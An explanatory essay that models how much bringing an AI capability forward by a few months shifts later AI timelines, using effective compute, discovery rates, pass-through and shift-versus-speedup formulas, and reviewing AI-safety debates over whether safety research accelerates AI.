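# Modelling the value of bringing an AI capability forward by a few months

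## What it means to bring an AI capability forward

Bringing an AI capability forward means making it arrive earlier than it otherwise would have. Suppose a research group finds a way to train AI models with a third less computing power, and another group would have found it three months later. The idea arrived three months early, but advanced AI won't necessarily arrive three months earlier, or any earlier. Estimating how the idea's date affects the date of advanced AI takes several steps, each with its own assumptions. People who work on AI safety have argued over those steps for years, mostly because some of them worry that their own research hastens the dangers they study.

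The example is made up, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that every leading AI company regularly finds ways to get more out of its computing power. These are often small improvements worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes a factor of 2, and very occasionally a factor of 10. The example's saving of a third falls between his small and medium cases. It is worth a factor of 1.5, since a model that used to take 150 units of computing power now takes 100.

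### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) lists computing power (compute), data and algorithmic advances as the three inputs that drive progress in the most advanced AI. Algorithmic advances are better methods that get more performance from the same compute. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform, and the number used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

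Algorithmic progress needs a unit as well, and the usual trick is to express it in compute. Take a fixed level of performance, and compare the training compute it needed under the old methods with what it needs under the new ones. The ratio is the efficiency gain. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, gives the standard definition that follows from this:

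effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

A laboratory that adopts the example idea and keeps its budget the same therefore trains as if it had one and a half times the compute. It will very likely keep its budget the same rather than spend less. As Amodei observed, companies put efficiency gains into smarter models because smarter models are worth so much to them. This is why an idea that lowers costs can affect when a capability arrives.

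An idea that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.5 is good but not exceptional. The Epoch AI essay's best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. It prefers the term "software progress" because cleaner and better-chosen training data may account for much of the gain. A tenfold improvement is equivalent to nearly six such ideas a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a lower range of two- to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study.

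The definition assumes that an idea saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which is clearly untrue of some ideas. The Epoch AI essay cites experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A laboratory that tests an idea on small models can therefore misjudge its value on large ones. The running example assumes a factor of 1.5 at every scale.

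Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, complicates the definition in a different way. It can cut the compute needed to match existing performance by a very large factor, but the stronger model has to exist first, so distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier. An idea that improved distillation would help followers catch up sooner without changing when the leaders reach a capability, unlike the example idea, which helps the leaders.

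Capability is harder to define than compute because the word covers anything an AI system can do, so a model of progress has to use a score in its place. Epoch AI suggests its own capabilities index or the logarithm of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system can finish at a given success rate. A capability threshold is a level that matters for some practical reason, such as the ability to carry out a month-long software project unaided or to help a novice develop a biological weapon. Scores on broad measures tend to rise steadily, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that specific abilities can appear abruptly, so nobody can predict the date of the weapons threshold from a compute trend alone.

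### Why the months do not carry over

The three months in the example come from comparing a history in which the group finds the idea with a counterfactual in which it doesn't and somebody else finds it later. The date on which somebody else would have found the idea is its replacement date. The advance, written Δ, is the time between the idea's actual arrival and its replacement date, and here Δ is three months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly subtracts a baseline when it defines marginal risk as the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

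The simplest model assumes that effective compute grows at a steady rate, every laboratory adopts the idea on the day it appears, and nothing else about the future changes. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, effective compute grows about fiftyfold a year, and the field needs a little over five weeks to gain a factor of 1.5 (ln 1.5 ÷ ln 50 ≈ 0.10 years). So for three months the field is about five weeks ahead of where it would have been. On the replacement date, the idea also appears in the other history, and the two histories are identical from then on.

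In that world, a threshold that the field reaches during the three months arrives up to five weeks early. A threshold two years away arrives on the same day as before, and no threshold arrives the full three months early.

These numbers are illustrative and depend on the growth rates. The five weeks become roughly nine at one end of Epoch AI's interval and roughly four at the other. Multiplying the rates together also treats compute and efficiency as separate. The transformer result casts some doubt on this, because part of the measured efficiency gain appears only when compute grows.

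The simplest world also leaves out nearly everything that people argue about. The group might keep its idea secret, so that other laboratories gain nothing until it leaks. The next large training run might not start for four months, by which time someone else would have found the idea anyway, so the early discovery would change very little. On the other hand, a better model might help its makers find their next idea sooner, or attract money that would otherwise have come later, and then the two histories would still differ after the three months.

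Pass-through is the share of an idea's advance that shows up as earlier arrival of some later capability. A pass-through of 1 means the capability arrives the full three months early, and 0 means its arrival date doesn't change. In the simplest world, pass-through is at most about 0.4 for a threshold inside the three-month window and zero for anything beyond it. If a lead compounds strongly enough, pass-through could in principle exceed 1. An estimate of pass-through therefore means little unless its author names the later capability.

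### From an idea's date to a change in value

Working out whether the early idea did good or harm takes four conversions, each of which requires information that the previous one does not provide.

| Conversion | What it yields | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Advance of the idea | Δ, the months between actual arrival and replacement date | Who else was working on the problem, how hard the idea is to find, how fast word would have spread |
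| Advance of the field | Δ × pass-through, the months by which a threshold moves | The size of the gain, the growth rate of effective compute, the date of the next training run, the reaction of rivals and investors, the distance to the threshold |
| Loss of preparation time | Months of safety and governance work that no longer fit in before the threshold | Which work takes a fixed amount of calendar time, and which speeds up along with AI |
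| Change in value | The difference in how well things turn out, on average | How far a month of preparation lowers the risk, and how much good the capability does by arriving a month sooner |

If every conversion is roughly proportional, the chain reduces to a short formula. Write p for pass-through, s for the months of preparation lost per month of earlier arrival, v for the value of a month of preparation, and b for the benefit of having the capability a month sooner:

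change in value ≈ Δ × p × (b − s × v)

With Δ at three months and p at 0.1, the threshold moves by nine days, so b, s and v apply to nine days rather than three months. As long as p is positive, the bracket alone determines whether the early idea was good or bad, and Δ and p scale the effect. Two people who agree that a discovery did harm can therefore still differ by a factor of ten on how much, if they disagree about Δ or p.

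The value of s usually gets too little scrutiny. Setting it to 1 assumes that each month off the timeline removes a month of preparation. This can overstate the loss, because some safety work cannot begin until researchers have systems close to the threshold to study, and if the whole schedule moves forward, that work starts earlier too. Treating the harm as proportional to the time lost is also an assumption, since losing the last month before governments would have signed an agreement could matter much more than losing an ordinary month of a sixty-month period.

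### Safety researchers and their side effects

The question came up among people working on AI safety. *AI acceleration from a safety perspective*, an early statement of it, defines "AI acceleration" as anything that shortens the time until transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It focuses mainly on acceleration as a by-product of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want. One of its examples is almost the same as the running example here: a researcher working on alignment happens to find a more efficient training technique.

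A common defence of such work is that it advances alignment more than capabilities, and so does good on balance. *A note about differential technological development* rejects that defence in most cases, arguing that some alignment research has to be done in sequence, so extra researchers cannot make up for lost years. A commenter there cited a paper in which Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika urge safety researchers to minimise their "capabilities externalities", the unintended boost to AI's abilities.

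Some people went further and stayed out of AI work, or held back alignment results. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* calls this "individual withdrawal" and argues that nearly all of it is highly counterproductive. Both camps were making claims about how large an acceleration would be. Withdrawing for fear of shortening the timeline makes sense only if p and Δ are large enough to outweigh what the research would have contributed.

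More recently, some safety researchers have wanted to deliberately speed up particular abilities, such as reasoning about questions that have no checkable answer, so that AI systems can take over part of the alignment work. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* raises the objection that weakness in those abilities also holds back AI research in general. Fixing it would probably speed up everything, leaving less time for projects like campaigning for a pause or developing ways to verify how others use their compute.

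That post also points out that people hold two beliefs about this kind of work that are hard to reconcile. They describe it as tractable and neglected by the big laboratories, but when discussing side effects, they say the laboratories have already done all the easy work. If the laboratories really are neglecting an idea, its replacement date is late for its harmful effects as much as for its useful ones.

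### Do leads compound or wash out?

Much of the disagreement comes down to a pair of intuitions about how the field responds to an early idea.

The first is that leads compound. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, makes this argument most bluntly. The company argues that progress along a line of research looks exponential until that line is exhausted, so a slight early gain makes a large difference later. It drew two rising curves, and the one that started slightly higher reached a "lethal" level of AI much sooner. It added that if every alignment researcher dismissed their own small contribution to the speed of progress, those contributions would quickly add up.

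The opposite intuition is that a head start has little lasting effect, because others would soon have done the same work. Conjecture was replying to a version of this argument from Paul Christiano, who had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Christiano thought that as the method grew more important, it became more certain that somebody would have developed it anyway. He expected the incidental contribution from safety research to be a small part of total progress.

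Commenters on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* debated its graph. One pointed out that the graph's "small" early lift equalled between a third and a half of all the time left before catastrophe. The same commenter argued that under exponential growth, compounding adds nothing to the time lost, which is just the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. Another agreed, but thought faster-than-exponential growth might support Conjecture's argument, and wanted someone to work through a quantitative model. Conjecture's side replied that the graph was only meant to remind people that compounding exists, and that more equations would be a poor use of time when nobody had a detailed enough model of AI progress to put into them.

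## When the idea would have arrived anyway

Nobody can observe a replacement date, because other groups stop looking for an idea once the first group publishes it. An estimate of Δ therefore has to come from a model of how often groups make discoveries, checked against cases in which two groups made the same discovery independently.

### A model of the wait

Suppose n other groups are working on the problem, and each has the same small chance of finding the idea on any given day, whatever the rest do. Write h for the rate at which one group finds it, per year. At h = 0.5, a group working alone would need two years on average. The rates add up across groups, so the chance that nobody else has found the idea after t years is e^(−nht), and the average wait is

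expected Δ = 1 ÷ (n × h)

With illustrative inputs of eight rival groups and h = 0.5, the expected wait is a quarter of a year, the three months used in the running example. Even when n and h are known exactly, three months is only an average. There is a 28% chance that at least one rival finds the idea within a month, and a 14% chance that none does within six months.

Only groups that are looking in roughly the right place and could test the idea if they had it count towards n, so n can be much smaller than the number of groups in the field. Conjecture made this point about the years before ChatGPT, when few machine learning researchers worked at the cutting edge and the market put little pressure on them. It warned researchers not to assume that what seems obvious to them is obvious to everyone.

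The rate h is harder still to pin down, and uncertainty about it changes the answer a lot. Suppose the group thinks its idea is probably obvious or ordinary, but allows a 10% chance that it is obscure:

| How findable the idea is | Rate per group (h) | Average wait with eight groups | Probability | Contribution to the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 2 a year | 0.75 months | 45% | 0.3 months |
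| Ordinary | 0.5 a year | 3 months | 45% | 1.4 months |
| Obscure | 0.025 a year | 60 months | 10% | 6 months |

The overall average wait is 7.7 months, and more than three quarters of it comes from the unlikely obscure case. The median wait is about five weeks. Averaging the three rates before applying the formula would give 1.3 months, which is too low by a factor of nearly six.

Smooth distributions behave the same way. If h follows a gamma distribution with mean m and shape k, where a smaller k means more uncertainty, the expected wait is k ÷ ((k − 1) × n × m). With eight groups and a mean rate of 0.5, the expected wait is six months at k = 2 and eighteen months at k = 1.2. It is infinite when k is 1 or less.

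The later threshold limits the average wait, which would otherwise be infinite. If the threshold is two years away, it makes no difference whether the idea would otherwise have taken five years or fifty, so any wait longer than two years can count as two years. This brings the average in the table down to 3.7 months, still about three times the median.

If a group keeps its idea secret for six months and no rival finds it, the probability that the idea is obscure rises from 10% to 60%, and the expected further wait before one does grows to about three years. In practice, rivals may have found the idea and kept it secret too, so their silence is weaker evidence than this calculation assumes.

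### How often people make the same discovery

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, such as the calculus of Newton and Leibniz. Ogburn and Thomas took this as a sign that inventions come when the surrounding knowledge is ready. But they compiled the list from histories of science and did not count discoveries that only one person made, so it can't show how common duplication is.

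Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that even discoveries made only once would often have been made again if other scientists had not dropped their projects on reading that someone else had finished. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries in detail. Two people or teams made 179 of them, three made 51 and four made 17. The discoveries came within a year of each other in about a fifth of the 264 cases, and ten or more years apart in about a third.

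The historian of science Derek de Solla Price noticed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that Merton's counts are close to what chance would produce. He imagined a thousand blindfolded people each picking one of a thousand apples at random. On average, 184 apples would be picked by two people, 61 by three and 15 by four. In that model, 37% of the apples go unpicked, and each person has a 63% chance of picking an apple that somebody else also picks. So if one group finds an idea, another would probably have found it too, but this is far from certain.

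Price's model fits worse for discoveries with many finders. It predicts about four discoveries with five or more finders, but Merton and Barber counted 17. Some ideas are evidently much easier to find than average, as one would expect if h varies widely from idea to idea. Merton's ten-year gaps are also consistent with this variation, since some ideas would be much harder to find than average.

More recent studies have better ways of finding the duplicates. *Idea Twins* (Bikard, 2020) searched for papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same brackets, a sign that they regard the papers as the same discovery. *Scooped!* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used the Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit the structures of proteins. Deposits are dated and usually stay confidential until publication, so the study could identify cases where two teams had solved the same structure before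 either could read the other's result. It found more than 1,600 such races, and the losing teams were only 2.5% less likely to publish.

This avoids Merton's problem of abandoned projects, at least for teams that had nearly finished. But protein structures are unusually well suited to races, since everyone can name the target in advance and most teams use similar methods. Machine learning researchers usually can't name an efficiency idea as a target before one of them has thought of it.

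The closest case in AI is the reasoning model, which works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and reported that accuracy improved with more reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer, but it did not publish its training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview, DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot, both released reasoning models with papers explaining how they had trained them.

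Ten weeks could be too low or too high an estimate of Δ. It could be too low because it measures how long rivals took once they knew that the approach worked, and without o1 they might have taken longer to commit to it. It could be too high because part of the ten weeks was spent training and testing a model, which takes time even when a company already has the idea. The episode is good evidence that keeping a method secret delays rivals only a little after a company has shown the result, but it is weaker evidence about an idea that nobody suspects exists.

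### The double discoveries of 2026

Twice in late 2026, AI systems at two companies settled the same famous problem at nearly the same time. The first of these problems was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a certain kind of logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. According to the hypothesis, every method of solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

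OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) dates Anthropic's core algorithm to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. An internal Claude model had found it with no human input, in 14 million output tokens. Within days, two researchers also posted follow-up proofs that aimed at simplicity (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). These proofs belong with the copies of o1, because the researchers already knew the answer.

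The second case came four weeks later. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column reported on 3 December that Anthropic had released a computer-checked proof that VP and VNP differ, and that OpenAI had released its own a few hours later. VP and VNP are algebraic relatives of P and NP, the classes of problems that are easy to solve and easy to check, respectively. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that VP and VNP were different. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) thought on a first look that the two proofs used similar techniques. But they reach different bounds, with Anthropic's the stronger, which would be odd if one company had simply copied the other.

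A constant discovery rate cannot easily explain this. If the chance of refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis had been steady since 1999, at a level that made one refutation likely in 27 years, the chance of a second finder within the same month would have been about 1 in 300. It is much more plausible that the rate jumped for both companies when their models became good enough. Something similar may have happened outside mathematics. MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) reported that an unreleased Anthropic model found an 18-year-old security flaw in server firmware that Google also found.

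If discovery rates jump in this way, Δ depends heavily on when the early idea arrives. An idea that arrives a year before the tools that make it easy to find may be a year early, while one that arrives just after them may be only days early, even if the problem had been open for decades.

A company with a finished proof has every reason to publish within hours of a rival, so the discoveries may have been further apart than the few hours between the VP and VNP papers. Famous problems also attract several companies at once. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, described OpenAI's release in early October of 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, but noted that the company's AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. The well-known cases of two companies solving the same problem come from the problems whose solutions were easier to find.

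### Do AI researchers shorten the wait?

AI will almost certainly shorten the wait for ideas that AI systems can find. If it makes every group five times as fast at finding the example idea, the expected wait falls from three months to 18 days. The number of groups may also rise, because researchers can use AI to search for ideas without running a frontier laboratory. Aaronson described a long-sought algorithm, published by three academics in November, for connecting all the points of a network with the least total weight. The academics credited the main ideas to OpenAI's 6.2 Astra and worked on checking and simplifying them.

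The average wait can fall much less than the median. If the obvious and ordinary ideas in the table above became five times easier to find and the obscure ones stayed as hard, the median wait would drop from five weeks to one, but the average would only fall from 7.7 months to 6.3. AI systems with similar training may also miss the same ideas, in which case adding more of them would do little to shorten the wait for the obscure ones.

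Experts disagree about which problems are obscure in this sense. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow told readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon. Aaronson would not rule out a proof within days. Fortnow's record suggests some humility about such forecasts. He admitted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that in 2022 he had failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years.

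It is also unclear how much of this applies to machine learning. Mathematicians publish their open problems, and a computer can check a finished proof, whereas a researcher with a new training method has to run experiments, and a gain on a small model may not hold on a large one. A theorem also doesn't have to be useful. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that would fit in any computer's memory. An efficiency idea that saved no compute on real training runs would be worthless.

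The 2026 cases show that two leading laboratories can have systems of similar research ability at the same time, and that these systems can independently reach the same deep result. This makes short replacement times plausible for machine learning ideas that take little compute to test. Mathematics offers little guidance on ideas whose value becomes clear only in a very large training run.

### Ideas with no replacement date

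All of this assumes that the field would have reached the idea eventually. In the debate over *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture's side questioned that assumption. They thought the current approach to AI, training a single general-purpose language model at ever greater scale, was a historical accident. On their account, GPT-2 and GPT-3 led the field to this approach by drawing everyone's attention to scale. Without those models, researchers might have continued with symbolic systems or divided problems among many small models.

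If that is right, some ideas have no fixed replacement date. An early success draws people and money to one approach, leaving fewer groups searching elsewhere. Without that success, those groups keep working on their own approaches and may never look for the idea. The formula doesn't work here because n depends on whether the idea arrived. The harm or benefit also can't be properly measured in months, because the early success changes which kind of AI gets built. Conjecture's side considered the present kind among the worse ones for safety, though they thought systems built purely on reinforcement learning, without language, would be worse still.

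Conjecture was answering a commenter who had argued that some ideas are too obvious to stay missing for long. The commenter's examples were training on human feedback and chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning. Neither needs long preparation, so a field that went without them for a while would quickly catch up or skip straight to a better version. For ideas like these, the argument still has force against the path-dependence objection.

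Conjecture had used the same example, chain-of-thought prompting, to argue the opposite. By its account, the trick took a few years to spread beyond a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game. The delay is somewhat shorter, about a year and a half, if measured from GPT-3's release in mid-2020 to Google researchers' well-known paper on the technique in January 2022. That is still a long time for something that anyone with access to the model could have tried in an afternoon. Seemingly obvious ideas can go undiscovered for a long time when few people are looking, as in 2020, but many more people are looking now.

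The path-dependence objection is strongest for ideas that open up a new approach, as GPT-3 may well have done. It is much weaker for a method like the example idea, which trains the existing kind of model with a third less compute. Every leading laboratory has people searching for such savings, so somebody else would very probably have found the idea, most likely within weeks or a few months.

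## Shifting the timeline versus speeding up progress

An efficiency idea that arrives three months early puts the field ahead for about three months. Its effect on a capability two or five years away depends on how the idea feeds into later work. People who argue about this often have different models in mind without noticing. Some assume the early idea moves everything after it forward by a fixed amount, while others assume it speeds up progress for a while.

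Write C(t) for the field's capability at date t, measured in effective compute or any other score that rises over time. A shift by δ turns that history into

C′(t) = C(t + δ)

On any date after the shift, the field is as advanced as it would otherwise have been δ later. If δ is one month, every later threshold arrives a month earlier. One due in March 2028 arrives in February 2028, and one due in March 2035 arrives in February 2035.

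A speedup multiplies the rate of progress by 1 + ε for a window of length W. In that window the field makes the progress that would otherwise have taken (1 + ε) × W, so it ends the window ahead by

time gained = ε × W

Suppose progress runs 3% faster for five years. At the end, the field is 1.8 months ahead of where it would have been. A threshold that was exactly five years away is reached after 60 ÷ 1.03 = 58.25 months, which is 1.75 months early. One that was a year away is reached only about eleven days early.

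When a temporary speedup ends, progress returns to its old pace but the field keeps its lead, so the timeline stays shifted. The philosopher Toby Ord describes this as the standard story in economics, where a burst of faster progress brings everything forward by a year and people benefit from then on. He thinks this story leaves out that humanity's trajectory must end some day, but that affects the value of a shift, not its length. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* distinguishes "advancements" from "speed-ups", which correspond to the two models here, though Ord's curve tracks how well things are going for humanity rather than AI capability.

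At first, the running example looks like a shift of a little over five weeks, as worked out in the first section. This quantity, ℓ, is the idea's worth in months of trend, and here it equals 1.24. But the shift ends on the replacement date, so any longer-lasting effect has to come from what researchers did with the idea before then.

### How one idea feeds into the next

If ideas arrive independently, finding one early has no lasting effect on progress. Each idea multiplies effective compute by its own factor and doesn't change when people find the next. Christiano leaned towards this view in *AMA*, an online question session in 2021. He thought it more likely than not that inventions like the ReLU, a simple function that made deep neural networks easier to train, are best seen as multipliers on top of hardware progress. He roughly guessed that human-level AI needed ten more factors of ten,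 half of them from software, and that the software half was equivalent to five to ten advances the size of the ReLU. On those numbers, one such advance multiplies effective compute by about 3 to 10, equal to three and a half to seven months of trend growth at the rates used here. He later added that he had answered in haste and that the numbers might imply shorter timelines than he expected.

This is the simplest world of the first section, where an early idea matters only if the threshold happens to fall while the lead lasts. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next H months of trend, the gain averages out at

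expected gain = Δ × ℓ ÷ H

With H at 36 months, the example idea brings the threshold forward by an expected 3 × 1.24 ÷ 36 = 0.10 months, or about three days. There is roughly a 12% chance that the threshold arrives early at all, and when it does, it is nearly four weeks early on average. If efficiency improves only twofold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, ℓ rises to 2.1 months and the expected gain to about five days.

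Here, Δ is the average wait for a replacement, which is 4.4 months in the previous section's table if waits longer than 36 months are counted as 36. Using this value raises the expected gain from three days to about four and a half.

The result is very different when the ideas form a chain, where nobody can start looking for the second until somebody has found the first, and so on. Finding the first idea three months early then brings the whole sequence forward, so the last idea and any capability that depends on it also arrive three months early. The gain equals Δ, whatever the size of the first idea. An idea worth two days of trend progress would give the same gain as one worth a year, provided that everything after it depended on it.

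Few ideas depend strictly on one another. Generative pre-training, the method behind the GPT models, didn't strictly require the transformer, because researchers had already pre-trained older designs such as the LSTM. But the transformer made pre-training much more attractive, and in a 2023 discussion Christiano described it as a natural thing to do once Google's researchers had introduced the transformer.

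A small calculation covers such cases. Suppose researchers find the next idea at rate a once they have the first one, and at a slower rate b before that. Bringing the first idea forward by Δ gives them Δ months of searching at the faster rate. As long as Δ is short compared with the wait for the next idea, the next idea then arrives earlier by about

Δ × (1 − b ÷ a)

If the first idea doubles the rate for the second, half of its advance carries over. If each later idea does the same for the next, the advance halves at each link, and three months shrink to about eleven days after three links. Setting b equal to a gives the independent case, where nothing carries over, and setting b to zero gives the strict chain.

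The running example is probably close to the independent end, because a method that trains a model with a third less compute does not obviously lead to the next method. But experiments also need less compute, so researchers can try more things in the three months before everyone else has the method, and some small part of the advance should carry over.

Research also has strands that run side by side. Before a laboratory can start a large training run it needs a training method, a data centre and suitable training tasks, and it has to wait for whichever is ready last. Bringing the last strand forward helps until another strand takes its place:

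gain = the smaller of Δ and the slack

The slack is how much later the idea's strand would have finished than the next-latest strand. If the training method would have been ready in month 24 and the data centre in month 23, finding the method three months early brings the run forward by one month. If the data centre was already going to be last, as hardware often is, the run happens no sooner. When nobody knows which strand will be last, the expected gain from a short advance of Δ is approximately Δ multiplied by the chance that the idea's strand will be last.

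When asked about COVID vaccines in his thread, Christiano doubted that human challenge trials, which deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to the virus, would have saved a year by themselves. He thought weeks or months was more plausible. He could believe that combining them with other human trials and some extra spending would have saved six to twelve months. He warned that he was speculating outside his field, but his answer is what one would expect if shortening one stage mostly makes the next stage the bottleneck.

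The same early discovery can therefore have very different effects:

| How the idea relates to later progress | Formula | Gain for a three-month advance |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of other ideas, threshold anywhere in the next 36 months | Δ × ℓ ÷ H | About 3 days |
| Doubles the rate of finding the next idea, three links before the threshold | Δ × (1 − b ÷ a)³ | About 11 days |
| One of three strands, each equally likely to be last | Δ ÷ 3 | About 1 month |
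| Every later step depends on it | Δ | 3 months |

### Estimates from the ChatGPT years

Most of the published guesses date from 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, investment in AI was growing rapidly, and safety researchers were arguing about whether their colleagues had helped cause that growth.

Christiano gave his estimates as changes in the rate of progress. He guessed that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed up the field by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress depends heavily on compute. If a tenth of all researchers worked on safety without worrying about side effects, he expected them to speed up progress by less than 1%, since they would not be trying to. Over five years, a 3% speedup brings a capability forward by the 1.75 months worked out above, and a 1% speedup by eighteen days. Either effect would take a tenth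 of the field, so one researcher's share is very small.

He applied the same reasoning to his own work on human feedback and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. His wild guess was that it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures fit the speedup formula, since 0.3% of three years is a little over three days. Together they imply that the lead did not grow afterwards.

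A critic of Christiano's argued that releasing ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The critic put total investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, counting internal spending at companies such as Google. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2–5% on that broad definition. He guessed that this increase would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the extra money lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

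These guesses roughly agree with his figure for researchers. If 10% more input gives 3% more speed, then 2–5% more gives about 0.6–1.5%, and a year at that faster pace gains two to five days. The critic still thought the effect was larger, because the new money was aimed more directly at AGI and might count for three to five times as much as the average dollar. There was also a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race between companies. Otherwise, they were using the same model and disagreed about ε by a factor of perhaps five.

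Headcount is a weak way to estimate ε, though, because a few people can matter far more than their numbers suggest. When Christiano argued in 2021 that he would be a small part of the field even if he worked on capabilities full-time, a commenter replied that people who were right about AI safety were probably also right about other things the field had missed. Others made a similar point in 2023, with human feedback as their main example. Christiano answered that clever ideas mostly don't matter much, and that the field had consistently overrated them compared with spending more on scale. He conceded one large exception, which was that some people who cared about safety had helped OpenAI train GPT-3. That probably did lead the field to correct its neglect of scale sooner, but they had done it on purpose. His 1% is an average for incidental effects, so it would be a poor guide to a project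 like GPT-3.

The largest estimate came from a commenter replying to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who had proposed that a careful AI company could help reduce risk. The commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had already shortened AI timelines by three to five months over the previous nine months. This guess rested mainly on the belief that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without a rival. The commenter expected the effect to grow, because an earlier product would bring in money and talent sooner and AI would help build better AI.

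This is a shift estimate with a pass-through of at least 1. It turns months of earlier product release directly into months of earlier transformative AI. Karnofsky called that a big leap, and a comparison shows how big. Suppose Anthropic really did cause both releases to happen four months early, and suppose the releases made the whole field faster by ε from then on. The field then spends four extra months at the faster pace, which brings later thresholds forward by

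4 months × ε ÷ (1 + ε)

| How much the releases raised the pace of progress | Gain from releasing four months early |
|---|---|
| 0.6–1.5%, as implied by Christiano's figures | 1–2 days |
| 10% | 11 days |
| 50% | 6 weeks |
| 200% | 2.7 months |

The full four-month shift would have lasted only if the field had made no progress until the releases. Two people could agree on how Anthropic changed OpenAI's schedule and still differ more than fiftyfold about the result, only because one assumed a shift and the other a small speedup. The middle rows best support the critics' case. ChatGPT may well have raised the pace by more than a few percent, since it changed what investors and rival companies did for years afterwards, but the field was already making progress before its release.

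The rest of the disagreement was about Δ. The commenter thought that OpenAI had almost no competitors with released products at its level, so it could have taken its time without Anthropic. Karnofsky thought the field had many players and plenty of pressure whatever any one of them did. He also pointed out that ChatGPT's release date was separate from the date of the underlying technology. With GPT-4's date held fixed, an earlier ChatGPT added only a few months of attention, at a time when the leading companies already had enough money to go at close to full speed.

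None of these numbers should be applied to the present unchanged. A speedup is worth more the longer it runs before the threshold, so 3% faster progress gains about three weeks if the threshold is two years away and less than two weeks if it is one year away. An early independent idea is worth more when the threshold is nearer, because the threshold is then more likely to fall within the idea's lead. With H at 12 months, the example idea's expected gain rises from three days to nine.

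### Can three months become more than three?

Karnofsky objected more generally to the claim that the loss would grow. He argued that the demonstrations that attract money and talent were nearly certain to happen before transformative AI. He could not see how bringing several of them forward by three months could bring the whole timeline forward by more than three.

The argument is sound under fairly mild conditions. If every event that affects AI progress happened three months earlier, including every discovery, investment, new chip factory and hire, transformative AI would arrive exactly three months earlier. Returning some of the events that help progress to their original dates could only delay that arrival or leave it unchanged. Moving only some events forward by three months therefore gains at most three months.

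AI systems that help to build better AI do not change this. They can widen the gap in effective compute between the two histories over time, but the lead in time still cannot exceed the three months by which the first event moved. This largely settles the dispute over Conjecture's graph of two rising curves. Faster-than-exponential growth can raise pass-through towards 1, but cannot push it above 1 on its own.

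Exceptions arise when something stays fixed to the calendar. Suppose a government sets its AI budget once a year, and a three-month advance makes an impressive result arrive just before this year's decision instead of just after it. The money then comes twelve months earlier. But a three-month advance has only about a one-in-four chance of moving the result ahead of an earlier budget decision, so the average gain is about three months, which is no larger than Karnofsky's limit.

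A more serious exception arises when something that would slow progress keeps its original date. Suppose governments are due to sign a treaty that would hold up AI development for two years, and without it the field would cross the threshold one month after the signing. With the treaty, the field crosses it 25 months after the signing. If progress runs three months ahead and the signing date stays the same, the field crosses the threshold two months before the signing, 27 months earlier than it otherwise would have. Karnofsky thought that ChatGPT had worked the other way, because its release also brought forward policymakers' attention. In his view, the more hope someone places in regulation, the more they should see this as offsetting the acceleration.

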